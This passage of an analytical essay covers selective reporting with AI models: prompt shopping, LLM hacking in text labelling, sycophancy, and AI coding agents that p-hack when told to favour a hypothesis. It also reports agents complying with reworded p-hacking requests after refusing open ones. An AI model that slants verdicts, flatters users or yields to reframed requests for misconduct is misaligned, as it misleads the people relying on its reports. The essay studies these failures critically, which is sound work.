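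The dispute is about how many published findings are false as a result. According to Replication Index's *Estimating the False Discovery Risk of Psychology Science* (2022), many later articles cited the 2011 paper as evidence of a high risk, or even a high rate, of false positives in psychology. Whether a high risk produces a high rate depends on how many of the tested hypotheses are true. If researchers detect every real effect and half their hypotheses are true, the four freedoms raise the false share of significant findings from 5% to 38%. If only one hypothesis in ten is true, it rises from 31% to 85%. Nobody knows what proportion of hypotheses are true, or how often researchers use all four freedoms at once. Estimates based on the strength of published results also differ between fields. In some literatures, a significance threshold of 1% seems enough to keep false findings below 5%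 of the total, while in others even 0.1% is not.

The best-known individual case is Brian Wansink's. His Food and Brand Lab at Cornell University published popular findings for over a decade, including one that larger plates make people overeat, and its work influenced public policy. Investigators found that the lab had often sliced and reanalysed its data and reported selectively until significant effects appeared (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026, *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*). Journals retracted eighteen papers, and Wansink resigned.

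AI systems can now do this kind of searching themselves. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, gave four AI research agents simulated financial data and asked each to build a model that forecast returns better than their historical average. The agents could examine many models before giving a verdict. In 110 datasets that contained nothing to find, their rates of reported success ranged from 16% (GPT-6.1 Sol) to 44% (GPT-6.1 Terra). A conventional test that corrected for trying several predictors gave a false positive in 8% of the same datasets. The agents broke no rule, because the instructions set no standard of evidence. A user who asks such an agent only once may still receive an answer that came from a long search.

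### People who stop checking when the result pleases them

Experiments suggest that people check unwelcome results for longer even when they don't intend to mislead anyone. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* describes the classic demonstrations, which the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez published in 1992. They gave people what they said was a test strip for a dangerous enzyme deficiency, telling some that it would turn green if they had the deficiency and others that it would turn green if they did not. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. People for whom green meant good health watched it much longer before accepting the result. In another experiment, people read damning information about a student one card at a time and could stop when they had reached a conclusion. They turned over more cards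 when they liked the student.

However, a bad diagnosis may be surprising as well as unwelcome, and it is sensible to double-check a surprise. *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation* (Gesiarz, Cahill and Sharot, 2019) separated the effect of unwelcome news from that of surprise. Its 84 participants watched telephones and televisions pass on a conveyor belt and judged whether they were in a telephone factory or a television factory, each of which occasionally made the other product. They could watch for as long as they liked and earned rewards for accuracy. Each had also "invested" in one kind of factory, and gained points for being in it or lost points for being in the other. These points didn't depend on their answers, so they gained nothing by wishful thinking.

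Participants still stopped sooner, and on weaker evidence, when they concluded they were in the factory they had invested in. When they were in the other factory, they misidentified it 31% of the time, compared with 25% for the factory they had invested in. A second study, with 92 people, found the same pattern. Neither study repeated Ditto and Lopez's procedure, but both found a moderate effect that supports their conclusion.

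Gesiarz and colleagues fitted a model in which evidence gradually moves a judgment towards one of two thresholds. In the best-fitting version, judgments started slightly closer to the welcome conclusion and moved faster when that conclusion was true. Further evidence can overcome a biased starting point, but it does less to correct a bias in how people weigh each new piece.

In *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs*, participants gathered more information about an option they had already chosen, especially when confident in it. The bias disappeared when the experimenter decided what they saw. The experiment tested the influence of earlier choices rather than hopes, but it suggests that fixing the number of queries in advance could help even a well-meaning official.

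A sincere user who rechecks only bad news may never notice the effect. Suppose each answer from an oracle is independently right 90% of the time, for both safe and unsafe hospitals. The user accepts "safe" at once, but asks again after "unsafe" and goes by the second answer. The user then wrongly clears 19% of unsafe hospitals instead of 10%, and wrongly condemns 1% of safe ones instead of 10%. If the two kinds of hospital are equally common, the user is still right 90% of the time overall, but 19 of every 20 mistakes clear an unsafe hospital.

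### What chat logs reveal

No published study appears to report how often chatbot users regenerate an answer, or why. The closest evidence comes from *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024), which reports user feedback of any kind on earlier replies in 485 of the first 1,000 multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and in 454 of 1,000 from another collection. Much feedback is not resampling, though, because a user who points out a mistake gives the model new information.

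*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) comes closer, with a category for repeated requests that contain no feedback. One user asked for phone wallpaper ideas, then sent the same request with "Best" added. Another asked for 20 more summer camp themes, then for another 20. The first user seems dissatisfied, but the second may just have wanted a longer list.

Researchers can't tell from existing logs why people repeat a question. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) notes that WildChat records when each reply arrived and a scrambled form of the user's internet address, but no ratings. Researchers could count repeated questions in such data without learning whether the first answer was wrong or merely unwelcome. WildChat's users also got free access in return for letting researchers collect their conversations, so someone looking for a convenient answer to show a council had a reason to use another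 service.

### How much repeated answers vary

How much a user can gain by asking again depends heavily on the question. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) reports forecasts from three identical requests for each of 6,075 survey responses. About 96% of the variance lay between survey responses and about 4% between repeated calls, so the standard deviation between calls was about a fifth of the overall one. If the forecasts are normally distributed, a user who takes the highest of ten raises the result by about 0.3 overall standard deviations.

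Liu ran AI agents three times on each of 40 datasets, half of which contained a real signal. Two runs on the same data reached different verdicts 12% of the time for Claude Opus 5.5, 15% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 20% for GPT-6.1 Terra. The Opus figure would have been about 42% if each verdict had been drawn independently at the model's average rates, regardless of the dataset. Most datasets therefore produced a fairly stable verdict, and the disagreement came from a minority of doubtful ones. When two runs disagree, the favourable verdict comes second half the time on average, so a second run raises the chance of getting a favourable verdict by 6 to 10 percentage points.

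Open-ended questions leave much more room for selection. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* describes repeated requests to Claude Opus 4.8 to pick out the main themes in 1,000 customer-support records. On a scale from 0 (two answers contain the same themes) to 1 (they share none), the average difference was 0.765. At that level, two lists of five themes would have little more than one theme in common. Dividing the records into batches did not reduce the difference, but giving the system a fixed set of categories reduced it to 0.104. An official who repeatedly asks for "the main risks of closure" in the same words could therefore get quite different lists and keep the one that leaves out ambulance times.

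A stable average can hide variation of this kind. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that bargain for their users, reports three runs of the small model Qwen3.5-9B. The model's overall success rate was 29% or 30% in each run, but it obeyed instructions planted by someone else in 57%, 46% and 47% of cases.

### Repetition as a measure of spread

Asking the same question many times is also an honest way to find out how settled an answer is. A well-known example comes from *United States v. Deleon* (2024), a robbery case in a US appeals court. Judge Rosenbaum's opinion for the court upheld a longer sentence for a man who had pointed a gun at a cashier, because earlier rulings required the court to treat the cashier as "physically restrained". In a concurring opinion, Judge Kevin Newsom agreed that those rulings decided the case but thought they were wrong, and described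 asking chatbots what the phrase ordinarily means.

Newsom had asked ChatGPT the question once and Claude twice, and was unsettled when Claude's second answer differed slightly from its first. He then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the same question ten times each, in a new chat every time. The answers varied in length and examples but shared what he called a "common core", that restraint involves bodily contact or some tangible object. A law clerk got much the same definition from an OpenAI model with the temperature set to zero. Newsom concluded that the variation was no cause for alarm, since members of the public would also word their definitions differently.

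A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, objected that when the same question gets different answers, the answers must be opinion rather than empirical fact. This goes too far, because people also disagree when polled, and the distribution of their replies is still a fact. A more serious problem is that thirty answers from three models measure how much those models vary, not how much English speakers do.

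Ten answers per model are also too few to reliably detect rare replies. If a model gives the same verdict all ten times, its true rate of giving a different one could be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. The official's oracle, which wrongly answers "safe" 10% of the time, would answer "unsafe" all ten times in 35% of such trials.

Unlike the official, Newsom printed all thirty answers in an appendix to his concurrence and described the earlier queries, so readers can check that he did not pick the convenient ones. He did choose the question, and he acknowledged that other researchers had asked models to apply a legal phrase to the facts of a case instead of defining it.

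### What a deterministic oracle would change

A deterministic oracle would end resampling, because it always gives the same answer to the same question. Setting a model's temperature to zero may not make it deterministic. In *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked two older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, each of a set of difficult science questions 100 times at temperature zero and still got inconsistent answers. Fixing the random seed can fail too. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* notes that, even with the same seed, a widely used program for running models does not reproduce its output exactly when it processes several requests together. The grouping of requests can change how the computer rounds its arithmetic, and a tiny difference can decide which of two nearly tied words comes next.

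A simpler method is to store the first answer to each question and return it to everyone who asks again. *Worth the Wait?* reports that the chatbot platform compar:IA already serves some answers this way. But if the stored answer is the one in ten that is wrong, an honest council that asks again to check it will get the same wrong answer. Newsom's method would also stop working, because thirty identical replies would not show how settled the answer was. If the oracle returns a probability, the stored answer still shows its uncertainty.

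Under any of these methods, a reworded question can still get a different answer. If each new wording has an independent 10% chance of producing "safe", rewording gives the official the same odds as resampling did. Even small changes in wording can be enough to change the answer. Meincke and colleagues found that beginning a prompt with "Please" instead of "I order you" shifted GPT-4o's accuracy on individual questions by up to 60 percentage points in either direction, although the shifts cancelled out across the whole set of questions.

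Determinism can make a selected answer more convincing. Thomas and colleagues ran most of their configurations at temperature zero, but changing the prompt could still produce effects that did not exist. They warn that such a result may look reproducible, because anyone who reruns the reported prompt on the same model is likely to get similar output. A council that repeats the official's exact question to a deterministic oracle will get the official's answer, and may take that as confirmation.

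## Prompt shopping and changing the model

If an oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, an official who wants a different answer has to change the question or the oracle. Prompt shopping covers both, along with changes to the settings. A configuration is one complete choice of model, prompt wording and settings. Ten wordings, five models and three settings already make 150 configurations.

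### Prompt engineering and sycophancy

Rewording a prompt is often good practice. Prompt engineers adjust a prompt until the model does a task well, and careful ones test each wording on cases with known answers. The official could collect forty past closures with known effects, find a wording that gets most of them right and use it for the new hospital. An official who is shopping instead chooses the wording based on the answer it gives for the new hospital.

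The two are hard to tell apart from outside, because both end with one polished prompt. They can also overlap. Testing on forty past closures can't reliably separate a wording that is right 90% of the time from one that is right 85% of the time, since the first gets 36 correct on average and the second 34, and chance typically moves each score by about two. The official may honestly arrive at six wordings that all did well, and then choose among them based on the answers they produce about this hospital. Kosch and Feger (2025), in *Prompt-Hacking*, call modifying prompts until the results fit a hypothesis PARKing, short for "prompt adjustments to reach known outcomes".

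Sycophancy, a model's tendency to say what the user seems to want to hear, is a different problem because it needs no selection. An official who mentions favouring closure may get a "safe" on the first try, without wanting to be flattered or discarding any answers. Selection can produce the answer a user wants even from a model with no sycophancy, as long as its answers differ between configurations.

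Sycophancy and selection can add up. Suppose that mentioning a preference for closure raises the chance of "safe" from 10% to 20% per query. Over ten independent queries, the official's chance of getting at least one "safe" then rises from 65% to 89%. If the developer trained the sycophancy away, that chance would only fall back to 65%.

The amount of sycophancy depends on how the user phrases the input. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same content as a question, a plain statement, a belief or a firm conviction. Questions drew almost no sycophancy, while the other forms drew more. Sycophancy also varies by topic. According to Anthropic figures quoted by Willison (2026), an automatic classifier found it in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those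 about spirituality. An official who asks a neutral question about a hospital therefore probably gets little help from sycophancy and has to rely on selecting among the answers.

Selection by a flawed test can also let sycophancy through. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) reports an experiment in which a model instructed to be sycophantic wrote 4,096 replies to each of a set of common misconceptions. The experiment used best-of-N selection, keeping the reply that scored highest on a preference model, which developers train to predict which replies people will prefer. Selection reduced sycophancy, but much less than an ideal test for truth would have, because the preference model sometimes scored a flattering reply above a true one.

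### What a choice of configuration can do to a conclusion

The largest measurement of shopping comes from research that uses language models to label text. A political scientist might have a model label thousands of sentences from party manifestos as economically left-wing or right-wing, then test whether Conservative manifestos contain a larger share of right-wing sentences than Labour ones. The model acts as an oracle that answers thousands of small questions, and the researcher reports one conclusion from the answers.

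*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) defines LLM hacking as reaching a wrong scientific conclusion because of how a language model was configured, whether by accident or on purpose. Let Φ be the set of reasonable configurations for a task, and let L(φ) be 1 if configuration φ leads to a wrong conclusion and 0 if it leads to the right one. The risk of LLM hacking is the average of L(φ) over Φ, which is the chance that a researcher who picks a reasonable configuration at random will reach a wrong conclusion. LLM hacking is feasible for a particular wrong conclusion if at least one configuration in Φ produces it, because a researcher who wants that conclusion can then try configurations until one gives it.

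To measure both, they took 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies, ranging from spotting humour to classifying political ideology, and wrote 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts. Eighteen models, from very small ones to GPT-4o, produced 13 million labels, using five to seven prompts per task. For each hypothesis and configuration, they tested the difference at the 5% level with the model's labels and again with human labels, and counted the model's conclusion as wrong if the two results differed. They set the temperature to zero, so the variation comes from models and prompts, with little or none from resampling.

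| Error | Average rate for one model's configurations (lowest to highest model) | Hypotheses for which some configuration produces the error |
|---|---|---|
| A significant difference where human labels show none | 26% to 33% | 94.4% |
| No significant difference where human labels show one | 32% to 59% | 98.1% |
| A significant difference in the opposite direction | 4% to 16% | 68.3% |

The middle column covers ordinary use. Baumann and colleagues combine its three errors into an overall risk by averaging the error rates for hypotheses with and without a real difference. The result is 31% for GPT-4o and 50% for the smallest models, barely better than the 53% they got from assigning labels at random. The risk also varied by task, from as low as 5% for detecting humour to above 65% for some models on ideology and similar categories. When the human labels gave a p-value close to 5%, false positives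 approached 70%.

Some of these errors are less serious than they sound. Near the significance threshold, a few changed labels can move a p-value from 0.06 to 0.04 while barely changing the estimated difference, which counts as a wrong conclusion in the study. That can't explain the reversals, which require a significant result in the wrong direction. The models are also old by now, and newer ones probably label more accurately. But the gains from size were shrinking within the study. Going from 1 to 8 billion parameters cut the risk for Llama models by nearly 14 percentage points, and going from 8 to 70 billion cut it by another 5.

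The right-hand column shows what a researcher could report by choosing among configurations. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one configuration produced a statistically significant difference. A researcher could also hide 98.1% of the real differences and reverse 68.3% of them. At least one configuration gave the right answer for 99.2% of hypotheses without a difference and 96.2% of those with one. For most hypotheses, then, a researcher could reach either the right conclusion or a wrong one, depending on the configuration.

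A journal could reduce shopping by requiring good models, but this wouldn't prevent it. When Baumann and colleagues kept only the seven best models, a shopper could still find a false positive for 69.7% of the hypotheses where no difference existed, and could make 68.1% of the real differences disappear.

These figures also show that the configurations share many errors. Each task had at least 90 configurations, and the average false-positive rate across the 18 models was 29%. If the errors had been independent, a shopper would have found a false positive practically every time. The actual success rate of 94.4% is what a shopper would get from about eight independent attempts. For the seven best models, with at least 35 configurations per task, the success rate is equivalent to about four. Shared errors prevent the shopper from getting a false positive for some hypotheses, as they do when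 the official asks several models about one hospital, but even four independent attempts at 29% each would usually produce one.

### Why wording explains so little of the average error

Baumann and colleagues also ran a regression to see what predicts a wrong conclusion, and prompt design hardly mattered. Whether the prompt included worked examples accounted for 0.1% of the explained variance, and whether it was detailed or concise accounted for 0.01%. The task accounted for 21%. These results seem to conflict with how easy deliberate hacking is, since it relies partly on rewording prompts.

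The conflict disappears once we separate a wording's average error from its error on a particular question. Suppose there are ten wordings and a hundred hypotheses, and each wording gives the wrong conclusion for a different ten hypotheses. Every wording has an error rate of 10%, so knowing which one a researcher used doesn't help predict whether that researcher is wrong, and wording explains none of the variance in error. Yet for each hypothesis, exactly one wording gives the wrong conclusion, and a shopper who tries all ten will find it.

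Choosing carefully among these ten wordings helps an honest researcher little, but a dishonest one who tries them all can mislead people about any of the hundred hypotheses. If all ten wordings failed on the same ten hypotheses, the dishonest researcher could mislead people about only those ten. The average error would be 10% in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart. The "Please" and "I order you" prompts that Meincke and colleagues compared also performed similarly on average but differed on individual questions.

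The details of the regression support the same conclusion. It explained only 15% of the variation in whether a conclusion was wrong, and the shares above are shares of that 15%. The remaining 85% includes the effect of a particular wording on the result for a particular hypothesis, which is what a prompt shopper exploits. The regression also recorded only two broad features of each prompt, so it could not detect how the effects of paraphrases differ. It included label accuracy as a separate predictor, so any benefit a good prompt has through better labels counts under accuracy instead.

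### The garden of forking paths

LLM hacking can be accidental because people make choices about a model without noticing, as they do in data analysis generally. In 2013 Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken described analysis as a "garden of forking paths". A researcher who runs a single test of a hypothesis fixed in advance can still have a high chance of a false positive if the form of the test depended on the data. With different data, the same researcher would have excluded different patients or compared different groups, and those choices would have seemed just as natural. The chance of a false positive therefore depends on the tests the researcher would have run on other data as well as the one actually run.

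Suppose the official looks at figures for four possible harms of closure, such as deaths within 30 days and ambulance times, before asking the oracle anything. Closure is harmful in all four respects, but each set of figures has an independent 10% chance of looking reassuring by luck, so there is a 34% chance that at least one does. The official asks the oracle one question, about whichever harm looks least worrying, and reports the answer in full. A complete log of the conversation would therefore show nothing wrong.

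These paths become visible when several groups of researchers analyse the same data. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes a well-known example in which 29 teams tested whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. Such projects are rare because they take months or years to organise.

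### AI agents that carry out the whole analysis

An AI agent can now do in minutes what each of those teams did. It writes code, runs it, looks at the results and reports a conclusion, so a user can easily collect many analyses of one question. Bertran and colleagues did this with four models and three datasets, including the one about referees. The other two datasets concerned the effect of AI tools on programmers' speed and the link between watching television news and holding consistent political views. The researchers specified which quantity to estimate and left the other choices to the agents.

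Each agent also received one of five personas. One described the hypothesis neutrally, another presented it as plausible, and a third presented it as implausible. The fourth included an instruction to look for supporting analyses within normal practice, and the fifth openly encouraged something like p-hacking. A separate AI system audited the full record of every run for invented results and invalid methods, and 3,303 of the 4,946 runs passed.

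Agents given the same data reached opposite conclusions even when the prompt didn't favour one. For television news, the estimates ranged from negative to positive, so a user who wanted a particular answer could run the agent again to try to get it. Personas made selection easier. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed between the most sceptical and most eager personas by 34 percentage points for television news and by 66 for programming speed. Telling an agent that the hypothesis was plausible had only a modest effect, and nearly all of the shift came from telling it to look for support. The choice of model also affected the results, more for referees and programming than for television news.

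The audit removed 57% of the runs with the most eager persona and 23% of the neutral ones, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. These percentages overstate the protection against a determined user, who can repeat the run until a report passes. If 43% of the runs with the most eager persona pass, the user needs about 2.3 runs on average to get a report through. The auditor examines one run at a time and cannot see how many others the user has discarded.

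Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, separate the choices made in an analysis from its verdict. They asked two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, whether more immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 human teams had already studied with the same data. Each agent worked on the question 20 times under each set of instructions. The table shows how many runs concluded that the hypothesis was supported.

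| Instructions | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| The agent has a stated belief that the hypothesis is true | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| The agent should select the results that best fit the hypothesis | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

With the last instruction, the share of Claude Code's verdicts that supported the hypothesis rose from 10% to 90%. The average share of its estimates that were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, rose only from 19% to 26%, a change that could be due to chance.

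In *AI Coding Agents Rival Human Methodological Diversity in Social Science*, an earlier draft of the same study, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues traced the change to the plans the agents wrote before starting. Under neutral instructions, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans contained an explicit rule for the verdict, such as requiring at least four of six estimates to be negative and significant. Under the instruction to select, only 8 did, and at least 10 of the 12 runs without a rule ended in support. Claude Code seldom relaxed a rule it had written. More often it wrote none, so nothing in the plan ruled out a favourable reading of mixed results.

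The same instruction hardly affected Codex. With 20 runs per condition, the smaller differences in the table could be chance, but the contrast between the two agents under the last instruction is too large to be. This difference is useful to a shopper, because an official who gets a balanced report from one agent can give the same instruction to another, and the council will see a report from a respected system either way.

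Both studies found that stating a belief has much less effect than giving an order, but they differ on what the order changes. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the bias to interpretation, since the estimates did not shift. In two of Bertran and colleagues' three datasets, the eager personas also produced lower p-values, so the bias affected the analysis itself. The evidence on human researchers is also mixed. Bertran and colleagues cite the original report on the 73 teams, which found little association between prior beliefs and results, while Alizadeh and colleagues cite a later reanalysis that linked researchers' views on immigration to their methods and conclusions.

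Agents sometimes refuse this kind of work. In *Do Claude Code and Codex p-Hack?*, Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) ran the two agents 640 times on four published political science datasets in which the original researchers had found little or no effect, with increasing pressure to find something significant. *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) says that the agents' estimates were stable under ordinary prompts, and that the agents refused open requests for significant results as scientific misconduct. But they complied with a reframed request for much the same search, and systematically tried many analyses. The estimates grew most where the research design left the analyst most freedom.

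A refusal of this kind also depends on the wording, so a user can shop for a prompt that avoids it. It still stops people who would not think of rewording the request, and an honest user who has slipped into asking for a result can learn from it that something is wrong. The role of the research design also suggests that a council can be more confident in an agent's analysis of a randomised trial, which leaves few choices open, than in its analysis of records from towns that differ in many ways.

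To study verdicts alone, Balani and Panda gave a model a fixed summary of statistical results and asked for an interpretation using one of four prompts: a neutral request, a request for honesty, a request for harsh criticism only, or a request for the best case for a meaningful result. They collected 480 replies across four kinds of results. A second model compared each reply with the correct interpretation and judged whether the reply misstated what the data showed.

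When an effect was genuine, requests for harsh criticism led to unwarranted doubt in 29 of 30 replies, compared with none of 30 under neutral wording. Requests for a positive case were much less successful. When the study was too small to settle the question, all 30 replies to such a request were wrong, but most of them firmly declared that there was no effect, the opposite of the case requested. When the apparent effect came from a confounding factor evident from the summary, none of 120 replies got the substance wrong, whatever the wording.

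In this experiment, a user could talk the model out of a real finding far more easily than into a false one. That helps the official, whose main obstacle may be a study that found more deaths after closures. If the official asks for harsh criticism of that study, the first reply will probably be a list of weaknesses that the official can pass on. A council that saw the request would discount the reply, since the official had asked only for weaknesses. For this reason, Bertran and colleagues argue that researchers should publish their exact prompts along with their code and data. Publishing the final prompt exposes a loaded question, but it doesn't reveal that a shopper tried other prompts before settling on a neutral-looking one. Baumann and colleagues therefore ask researchers to document every combination of model and prompt they tried.

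### Whether to use language models for analysis at all

Kosch and Feger would avoid most of these problems by not using language models for most data analysis tasks. Their advice is "just don't do it". They accept that p-hacking is harmful, but point out that it misuses neutral statistical tools and that others can uncover it by repeating the analysis. A language model is not neutral because its output reflects its training data. The output also changes with small changes in the prompt's wording, and nobody can see how the model arrived at a given label. Even correct use therefore can't guarantee a valid result. They allow exceptions where researchers show that traditional methods would be inadequate, repeat the prompts to check that the results are stable, record how they arrived at the final prompt, and register prompts in advance.

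Kosch and Feger's paper is an opinion piece without data of its own. When a model's labels are the data, Baumann and colleagues' results support many of its objections. The objections apply less well to an agent that analyses a dataset, because the agent usually leaves behind code that anyone can read and run again without the model. Traditional methods also compare less favourably than Kosch and Feger suggest, since 29 human teams with one dataset on red cards split 20 to 9.

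There is direct evidence that agents can reliably carry out analyses that someone else has specified. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) tested Claude Code and Codex on 221 tasks from 54 papers, using the original data and code, and concluded that agents are starting to be reliable at running established analyses. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had agents write the analysis code from scratch. For the three best agents, more than 85% of the estimates had the same sign as the original, and more than 70% fell within the original's 95% confidence interval. In Alizadeh and colleagues' study, both agents reproduced one paper's estimates perfectly with the original code. With only a description of the methods, they matched the direction and significance of 69% and 78% of the estimates, and many of the mismatches came from choices the paper had not reported.

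These results resolve the concern about competence, but they are weaker evidence about selection, because the target of a reproduction is known in advance and the user can't pick a result they prefer. In the hospital case, the official chooses the analysis, and a highly competent agent will carry out a slanted analysis as faithfully as a fair one.

For labelling tasks, the usual safeguard is validation, which means checking the model's labels against a sample of human ones before trusting the rest. Baumann and colleagues reviewed 93 papers on using language models to label text. Of the 85 that recommended the practice, 48 didn't address validation. Baumann and colleagues favour validated use and treat a model as an instrument that needs calibration. However, a high accuracy score doesn't guarantee correct conclusions. On one task, they found labels that scored 93% but led to wrong conclusions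 half the time. Even a few errors can distort a comparison if they favour one side. If a model mislabels 4% of right-wing sentences, and all of those are in Labour manifestos, the difference between the parties will look larger than it is. Researchers therefore need to use the validation sample to check whether errors fall evenly on the groups they are comparing. In the tests by Baumann and colleagues, even a hundred human labels used alone guarded better against false positives than a full set of model labels.

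Validation also helps an honest researcher more than it hinders a shopper. It removes bad configurations, but a shopper can still choose among those that remain, as with the seven best models. Limiting that choice requires researchers to commit before they see the answers. Thomas and colleagues propose that they commit to a model that does not exist yet.

When analysis takes little effort, it is also easier to check someone else's choice. The statistics blogger Jessica (2026) observes in *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* that anyone can now have a coding agent replicate a paper's analysis and then vary every reasonable decision in it, which statisticians call a multiverse analysis. Bertran and colleagues tried a version of this on the referee data, giving agents one human team's documented method and letting the agents depart from it where they saw good reason.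 The new estimates clustered around the team's original one, so the choices the team had left unstated made little difference to its result.

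## Selective reporting and what an audience can infer

The council usually sees one answer and not the search that produced it. To judge how much weight to give that answer, the council has to ask how likely the official was to find one like it even if closing the hospital were unsafe. Knowing how many times the official could have asked helps the council estimate this, but the wording of the answer doesn't help.

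### What one reported answer is worth

In the example so far, closure is unsafe, but the council doesn't know that. Suppose it starts with even odds, and the oracle is right 90% of the time whether closure is safe or unsafe. If the official asks once and reports the answer whatever it is, the council will hear "safe" 90% of the time when closure is safe and 10% of the time when it is unsafe. The ratio of those probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, is 9. By Bayes' theorem, a council that hears "safe" should multiply its prior odds by this ratio, so even odds become 9 to 1 and it should be 90% confident that closure is safe.

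Suppose the official can ask up to 20 times and shows the council a "safe" if one appears. If errors are independent, a "safe" will almost certainly appear if closure is safe, and will appear 88% of the time if it is unsafe. The likelihood ratio drops to 1.14, and a reported "safe" now justifies only 53% confidence that closure is safe.

| Queries the official could make | Chance of a "safe" to show if closure is safe | Chance if closure is unsafe | Confidence the council should have |
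|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| 2 | 99% | 19% | 84% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 41% | 71% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 65% | 61% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 88% | 53% |
| 44 | over 99.9% | 99% | 50% |

These figures improve if the oracle's errors are correlated across queries. If the oracle is always wrong about one hospital in ten and always right about the rest, asking again changes nothing, and the council can stay 90% confident in a "safe" report. If it errs 20% of the time on half the hospitals and never on the others, a "safe" report from an official with 20 queries should leave the council 67% confident. The council therefore needs to know both how the oracle's errors are correlated and how many queries the official had, and it will rarely know either.

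The 53% is an average over searches that took different numbers of queries. Suppose the official stops at the first "safe". If it came on the first query, the council should be 90% confident. If it came on the second, the earlier "unsafe" cancels it and the council is back at 50%. On the third query the figure is 10%, and on the fourth about 1%. The council can work this out from a truthful count of the queries, without the full log, because every answer before the last must have been "unsafe".

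If the official had asked all 20 times and shown every answer, a majority verdict would have been wrong less than once in 100,000 cases, assuming independent errors. Selective reporting discards nearly all of that evidence, and what remains comes mostly from the cases where the official shows nothing. An official with 20 queries fails to get a "safe" answer 12% of the time when closure is unsafe and practically never when it is safe, so a council that knows about the search and hears nothing can be almost certain that closure is unsafe.

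Hearing from the other side helps less than one might expect. If an opponent of closure also has 20 queries and looks for an "unsafe" answer, then 88% of the time both sides find the answer they want, and their reports cancel out exactly. In the other 12% of cases, one side does not find the answer it wants, which settles the matter.

### Why silence should count as bad news

Economists have studied a more hopeful possibility, that a suspicious audience can force full disclosure. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains it with boxes that each hold between zero and 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in a box and may label it vaguely or not at all, but may not lie, because buyers can count the apples afterwards and demand their money back.

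Buyers who read "at least six apples" on a box should conclude that it holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, they should conclude that an unlabelled box is empty. Sellers who expect buyers to think this way will print the exact number. This argument is called unravelling because it works down from the top. Sellers with 100 apples gain by saying so, so buyers infer that a seller who says nothing has at most 99. Sellers with 99 then gain by saying so, and this continues until only sellers with empty boxes have nothing to gain.

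Milgrom (1981) reached the same conclusion in *Good News and Bad News* for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can hide any of them but not misreport them. If buyers can tell when he is withholding data, they assume the missing data are as bad as possible, so he does best by disclosing everything.

The same reasoning applies if the council knows the official collected exactly 20 answers. If the official shows only one "safe", the council should conclude that the other 19 were "unsafe", because an official with two "safe" answers would have shown both. Those 20 answers together would almost prove that closure is unsafe. The 53% calculated above applies when the official stops at the first "safe", or when the council will look at only one answer.

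Milgrom also considered buyers who can take in only a few facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and buyers assume that the rest are no better than the worst one they saw. These reports can still be informative. Suppose the council has time to read five answers from an official who made 20 queries. If closure is unsafe, the official will have five "safe" answers to show only 4% of the time, so seeing five justifies 96% confidence that closure is safe. But if the official made 100 queries, five "safe" answers will be available 98% of the time even when closure is unsafe, so seeing five justifies only 51% confidence.

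### When nobody knows how many answers exist

Both versions of the argument depend on the audience knowing what the seller has. In Grossman's version, buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. Milgrom pointed out that buyers in his version can in effect verify the seller's statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggested treating the amount of data as a random number that nobody can check, but did not pursue the idea.

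A few years later, the accounting scholar Ronald Dye asked in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing what the firm will earn. Gao (2022), in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*, summarises the model that came out of this work. In that model, a sender may have no evidence. Senders with good evidence disclose it, while those whose evidence falls below some threshold stay silent, and the audience can't tell them apart from senders who have none.

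In the apple example, suppose every number from zero to 100 is equally likely and only half of sellers have counted. Some unlabelled boxes now come from sellers who don't know the number, and those boxes hold 50 apples on average. A seller who has counted fewer than about 41 does better to leave the label off, and buyers who see no label are right to expect about 41. If 90% of sellers have counted, the threshold falls to 24, and if 99% have, it falls to 9. Unravelling is complete only when buyers are certain that every seller has counted.

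A council dealing with a chatbot user is more likely to be unsure how many answers the chatbot gave than whether it gave any. Suppose half of all officials ask once and report the answer honestly, while the other half ask up to 20 times, looking for a "safe" answer. A council that can't tell them apart should give any reported "safe" 66% confidence. That is too low for an honest official's answer, which deserves 90%, and too high for a searcher's, which deserves 53%.

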